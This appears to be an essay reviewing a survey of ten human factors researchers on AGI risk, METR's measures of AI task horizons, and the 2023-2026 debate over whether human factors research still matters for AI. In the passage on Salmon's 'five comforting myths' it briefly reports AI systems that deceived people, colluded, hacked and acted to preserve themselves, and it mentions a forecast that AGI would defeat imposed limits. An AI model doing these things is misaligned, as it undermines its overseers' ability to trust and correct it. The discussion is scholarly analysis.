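In the abstract, Salmon and colleagues report broad agreement that AGI potentially poses an existential threat. Their table of the risks each person named gives this only moderate support. Six of the ten entries include an existential threat. They belong to Salmon and to Baber, Carden, Hancock, Read and Stanton, all of whom had already written about AGI with him. The entries for Burns, Cooke, Cummings and McLean do not include one.

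Even six is a generous count, because only Carden, Read and Salmon are clear cases. Baber wrote only that if AGI presents an existential risk, alignment might be one approach to it. Stanton described a range that ran from tasks done badly to threats to humanity's future. Hancock did call the risk existential, but the loss he specified was the independence of individual people. The word "potentially" makes the claim easier to defend, and all ten researchers put their names to it. Salmon's closing summary is more accurate, since he reports a consensus that AGI could significantly threaten health and wellbeing and says that a number of the answers mentioned existential threats.

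The abstract also lists four activities that HFE should undertake. They are the only four that more than one person proposed, and all four are Salmon's:

| Activity | Who proposed it |
|---|---|
| Collaborate with AGI developers | Burns, Carden, Read, Salmon |
| Embed HFE throughout the AGI lifecycle | Carden, Salmon |
| Publish HFE work in other disciplines | Burns, Salmon |
| Apply systems HFE methods | Read, Salmon |

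These summaries omit some of the dissent. They give Hancock's recommendation as "imposing limits on AGI" but leave out his prediction that the AGI would defeat those limits. The paper ends by urging HFE specialists to embed themselves in AGI development programmes, although Cooke, one of its signatories, had written that nobody should waste time developing AGI.

The ten agreed more about AI than about AGI. All of them, Cooke included, thought that knowledge of people and work could contribute to the design of AI, and several thought that HFE had little influence on it so far. Five named teamwork between people and AI as a critical concept, and five named cognitive work analysis as a method. Salmon took the variety of the other suggestions as further support for his 2021 claim that every HFE concept is relevant. The suggestions could also vary because nobody yet knows which of them work for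 AGI.

### The forecasts and AI progress to late 2026

Some of these positions depend on what AI could do in 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR estimates for AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model should complete half the time. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that called for judgement and had no checkable answer. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed were good enough to use.

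This weakens the objections that relied on AI being narrow or AGI being remote. Cummings's description of ChatGPT does not fit current models, and McLean's belief that AGI was a long way off looks much less plausible. Stanton's confidence that HFE could do its work before AGI arrived also looks less justified. Cooke's claim that AGI is impossible is harder to defend, though the results do not refute it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours.

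Cooke's question of why anyone should want AGI still stands, as do Baber's doubts about quantifying values and Burns's concern about what machines learn from people. Overtrust may well be a bigger problem now, because users get less practice at noticing errors when a system makes fewer of them. The pace of progress also supports McLean's complaint about slow methods and Hancock's about slow standards. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that models can handle would double more than three times during a year-long systems analysis.

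## The dispute over the discipline's relevance to AI, 2023 to 2026

Several of the ten researchers thought that HFE had little influence on AI. Over the next three years that complaint grew into a public dispute about whether the discipline still mattered. The dispute concerns HFE and AI in general, with self-driving cars and chatbots as the usual examples, so it doesn't settle how dangerous AGI would be. It bears on Salmon's call because he wants HFE specialists to influence the most capable AI anyone builds, and their record with weaker systems gives some indication of whether they can.

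In *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gudela Grote, a work psychologist at ETH Zurich, wrote that the HFE community had been "strangely quiet" about AI while other disciplines debated it. She wanted the discipline to help decide when AI should replace a person's work and when it should support the person. She also wanted it to match control with accountability. A doctor who signs off hundreds of AI-read scans a day, for example, is blamed for missing a tumour they had no realistic chance of finding. Finally, she wanted the discipline to address imbalances of power among people with a stake in AI, such as a firm that buys a scheduling system and the staff whose shifts it sets.

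Grote proposed that the community turn ethical principles into design principles, which makes sense because engineers can't work from an instruction as general as "be fair". She also wanted the community to take a broader view of design, pursue research with other disciplines, and strengthen its "macro-turn", the move from studying workstations to studying organisations and society. Much of this is close to Salmon's programme, but Grote starts from decisions that employers are making now, so her case doesn't depend on forecasts about AGI.

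### A score of 4.95 out of 10

*The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors at 75* (Salmon, Burns and colleagues, 2024), written for the anniversary of Britain's professional body, presents 18 HFE professionals' answers to five questions about the discipline's impact, problems and future. All 18 are co-authors of the article. Most were university researchers, and the others included practitioners from consultancies, the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, but none worked for an AI developer. Five had answered Salmon's questions about AGI the year before.

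On average, the respondents rated HFE's impact on the world at 4.95, on a scale from 1 for no impact to 10 for its full desired impact. They agreed that the discipline's impact had been limited, and they wanted more qualified practitioners, wider awareness of HFE and a smaller gap between research and practice. AI was among the future directions they discussed most often. Most expected the world to still need HFE in another 75 years, though many thought its methods would have to change.

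It is easy to read too much into the score, because eighteen insiders rated their discipline against what they would like it to achieve, and an ambitious respondent would give even a fairly successful field a low mark. Salmon's own comment was more informative. He called the failure to influence narrow AI "arguably our most significant failure as a discipline".

### The charge that HFE is fading

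Three months later, de Winter and Eisma (2024), two researchers at Delft University of Technology, used both the score and Salmon's comment as evidence of the discipline's decline, and saw no reason to celebrate an anniversary. They wrote in *Ergonomics & Human factors* that the score was probably too generous, because people were rating their own discipline and sometimes their own research.

One of their five criticisms was that HFE's main concepts are incoherent. Researchers define mental workload as distinct from a task's demands, a person's effort and their performance, yet the most widely used workload questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, includes questions about all three. They also complained that few HFE researchers share their data, which makes it hard to build on earlier results.

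Their criticism of the field's experiments is more specific, and I think it is the best of the five. Hundreds of studies have put people in a driving simulator with an automated car that asks them to take over, typically with five to seven seconds to avoid a crash. De Winter and Eisma object that hardly any real car works like this. In the driver-assistance systems people use, the driver may have about one second, and often has to act before the car detects a problem. Researchers have barely studied these "silent" take-overs. This gap should worry Salmon too, because the AGI failures he fears most would also come without an alarm.

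The remaining charges are that industry ignores HFE research on automation, and that other disciplines and large technology companies are absorbing the field. De Winter and Eisma thought HFE might be watching AI safety from the sidelines "with little real expertise and authority". They read Salmon's wish for HFE to lead on AI as a familiar pattern in which researchers attach themselves to each new technology, warn that it is dangerous and apply for a grant.

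That criticism is a little unfair to Salmon, who was writing about AGI in 2019, well before it was fashionable. But he could not have replied by naming an AI system that his work had changed. De Winter and Eisma also describe HFE specialists arriving late, as Salmon had complained in Atlanta, but they blame the researchers.

They went furthest in suggesting that the decline might be justified. They argued that neural networks could support people without any HFE theory because companies tune them to user satisfaction or profit, as measured by clicks and stated preferences, and "nothing more is needed". This is the weakest part of the article, because people can keep clicking on a feed that makes them miserable, and the clicks will not show it. MILTON's measures would miss the drivers of older cars in the same way.

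### Salmon's reply and the other commentaries

*Ergonomics*, which had published the attack, put ten commentaries online in 2025 and printed at least the original article and Salmon's reply in an issue dated 2026. In *As some things fade, others amplify*, Salmon (2026) wrote that self-criticism is healthy and essential in any science. He agreed with some of the points, thought others gave only part of the picture, and rejected the rest. He conceded a great deal on relevance, writing that HFE is not more relevant than ever, though it should be with technology advancing so quickly.

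De Winter and Eisma later answered all ten commentaries together, and their summary includes more of Salmon's objections. He accepted that a gap exists between research and practice, but thought De Winter and Eisma had overlooked systems approaches and areas such as physical ergonomics, rail and process automation. He pointed to HFE's effect on regulations and standards. He also said the discipline had been having this argument for decades, and that some of the faults belong to academic research generally. They list him among those who think the field is thriving, which is hard to reconcile with his acceptance of the gap.

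The other commentators did not unite in defending the field. Hancock, writing with G. M. Hancock, thought it could survive only if it repaired its weak theory, increased its impact and worked out what it was for, a view consistent with his pessimism in 2023. Guy Walker and Philip Greening thought the original attack should have been bolder. They warned that HFE's outdated methods could let other fields overtake it, although they thought the need for its expertise was growing. Steven Shorrock and Nuno Cebola reported a shortage of HFE specialists in air traffic control and related sectors, as universities offered fewer accredited programmes.

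Mica Endsley, who developed the best-known theory of situation awareness, and Farzan Sasangohar gave the fullest defence of the discipline in *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025). They pointed to aviation, medical devices and nuclear power, where detailed HFE guidance exists and regulators require developers to test products before approval. They blamed weak regulation when companies ignored HFE.

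Both sides used Tesla as a test case. De Winter and Eisma had said that Tesla ignored the discipline's warnings about automated driving, with no sign of a significant rise in fatal accidents. Endsley and Sasangohar replied with recalls and documented deaths. They added that American law does not require carmakers to pass regulatory tests before releasing such features or to report detailed accident data, so nobody can properly compare Tesla's Autopilot with manual driving in similar conditions. They are right about the missing data, and this undermines de Winter and Eisma's claim. It also means that HFE researchers can't use accident rates to show that their warnings were right.

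The two sides also disagreed about situation awareness, a concept Salmon wants to extend to AGI. Endsley's review of 243 studies found that objective measures of situation awareness predicted performance in 89 per cent of cases, with an average correlation of 0.46. De Winter and Eisma preferred a meta-analysis by other researchers that put the correlation at 0.26. Situation awareness would account for about a fifth of the variation in performance at the higher figure, and about 7 per cent at the lower one.

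Salmon's programme could still be viable if the lower figure is correct. De Winter and Eisma don't object to finding out whether an operator understands a situation, only to treating the result as something in the mind that causes good or bad performance. An engineer doesn't need a theory of situation awareness to test whether MILTON's controllers know what it plans to do next.

The dispute had reached the American society's annual meeting by the autumn of 2025. *Whither Human Factors in the Era of AI?* (2025), published in the meeting's proceedings, rebuts two articles in *Ergonomics* that seemed to question the discipline's purpose and necessity.

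### AI skills or systems thinking?

The rejoinder to the ten commentaries appeared in June 2025. In *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) insisted that HFE was still fading because other disciplines were now answering the important questions about people and AI. They looked at the 134 papers from a leading robotics conference. About 9 per cent had "human" in the title, and these dealt with subjects such as how robots learn from demonstrations or predict what a person intends. The conference papers cited very little HFE research.

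They were not impressed by influence on regulation either. In their account, a company introduces a technology, HFE researchers notice what has gone wrong and help write new rules, and the discipline then cites those rules as proof of its impact. They also thought regulation could stifle innovation. Their criticism is reasonable when applied to counting documents as evidence of impact, but less convincing when applied to the rules themselves, since a rule that stops a dangerous design has had an effect whoever claims credit for it.

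De Winter and Eisma sound rather like Salmon on the pace of AI. They predicted that within five to ten years generative AI would extensively support or even replace office workers, designers and academics, and they wrote of self-improving AI outpacing HFE researchers. But they were optimistic about what the technology would do for society, and worried instead that HFE would miss it.

Their remedy is for HFE researchers to learn AI skills and adopt data-driven methods. As a demonstration, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview score nine instrument dials from a 1949 study on eight statements, including one about visual appeal. They repeated this 475 times and averaged the scores. The averages correlated strongly with how often 176 people in the original study had misread the dials and how long the readings took.

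If this works generally, a designer could screen dozens of displays in an afternoon and test only the best few on people. But the evidence is quite weak, because there are only nine dials and Gemini may have learned the 1949 results from its training data. De Winter and Eisma mention this possibility but think critics usually exaggerate it. Predicting errors on new dials before anyone had tested them on people would be much stronger evidence.

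They warned that people who take systems thinking too far end up where "everything relates to everything and nothing is empirically testable". They cited in support James Reason, the psychologist whose work did much to turn accident research towards systems. Reason later asked whether investigators were looking too widely for causes and whether the shift towards systems had gone too far.

Four months earlier, Salmon had argued nearly the opposite in an article for the general public. *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety* came out in The Conversation in February 2025, in the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris. He had just attended a conference on AI safety in the same city, where speakers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He came away thinking that governments and the public neglect AI safety because they believe five comforting myths.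 His university republished the article as *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*.

Three of the myths are about the technology: that AGI is only science fiction, that today's narrow AI is nothing to worry about, and that current systems aren't intelligent enough to be hard to control. Salmon answered the third by citing systems that had deceived people, colluded, hacked and acted to preserve themselves. He thought it made no practical difference whether this counted as intelligence. The fourth myth is that regulation will be enough. Salmon wanted standards, training, incident reporting and other controls as well.

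The fifth myth is that the risk comes from the AI alone. Salmon gave his usual sociotechnical answer and called for controls on all the interactions in the system around the AI. He expected interactions between AI systems to matter more as agents spread, and said that researchers had done little work on them. Teams of agents are now common, so he was right to raise the subject. But an organisation with a limited budget can't control every interaction. The MILTON study alone found hundreds of risks, and a safety manager would need a tested way to decide which to deal with first.

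The charge of untestability is most damaging on prediction, which Salmon's AGI programme depends on. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that there is too little evidence that systems methods are reliable and valid, and that too few methods can predict behaviour. Four months after the rejoinder, *Ergonomics/human factors and the future of work* (2025), a paper linked to the International Ergonomics Association, offered more of what the critics disliked. It uses causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show how one trend affects another, to connect technology, climate change, the supply of workers and informal work. Such a diagram can suggest a connection that nobody had considered, but it is hard to see what would prove it wrong until someone attaches quantities and dates to the arrows.

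The claim that "nothing is testable" still goes too far, because a second team could repeat the MILTON study, and any team can record its forecasts and check them later. Salmon's best reply is that the data-driven alternative lacks the data he most needs, because there are no records of AGI accidents to learn from and he wants controls in place before any accidents happen. Gemini, by contrast, scored dials after people had been reading them for decades.

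De Winter and Eisma could fairly answer that AI agents already in use produce many records. An analyst could map a company's agents, staff and procedures, predict which missing information will cause problems, and compare the predictions with six months of logs. The test would require both systems methods and the AI skills that de Winter and Eisma want HFE researchers to learn. Neither side has published such a test.

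### Who is using HFE work on AI?

The discipline's professional bodies have begun to speak out on AI. Endsley and Sasangohar report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is working with the HFE community on its AI standards, though they agree that HFE needs to be more firmly integrated into AI's development. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, from the American society, HFES, addresses uses that range from chatbots to air traffic control. In advice on US competitiveness in AI, HFES (2025) recommended that every AI output carry a label stating that it is computer-generated and identifying its sources, so that people could decide whether to disregard it. A label helps someone reading an answer, but it would do much less about an agent that acts before anyone reads its output.

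AGI has a small place in the discipline's wider agenda, judging by the headings in one recent paper. *Grand challenges for human factors and ergonomics* (Stanney, Thatcher and colleagues, 2025), which Salmon and Endsley coauthored, sets out six challenges. Five of them are climate change, education and training, personalised health, changes in how society thinks, and the future of work in industry. None of these five headings mentions AI or AGI, although AI will affect most of them.

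Evidence that AI developers have changed a system because of HFE research is much harder to find. Endsley and Sasangohar's best example is Waymo, which they say went straight to full automation because of the human-factors problems with partial automation. They cite no source for Waymo's reasons, and a company could reach the same decision by watching its own test drivers lose concentration. Even if HFE research did persuade Waymo, it persuaded the company to remove the human driver. An AGI developer could decide to remove human supervisors for the same reason, which is close to the outcome Salmon is trying to prevent.
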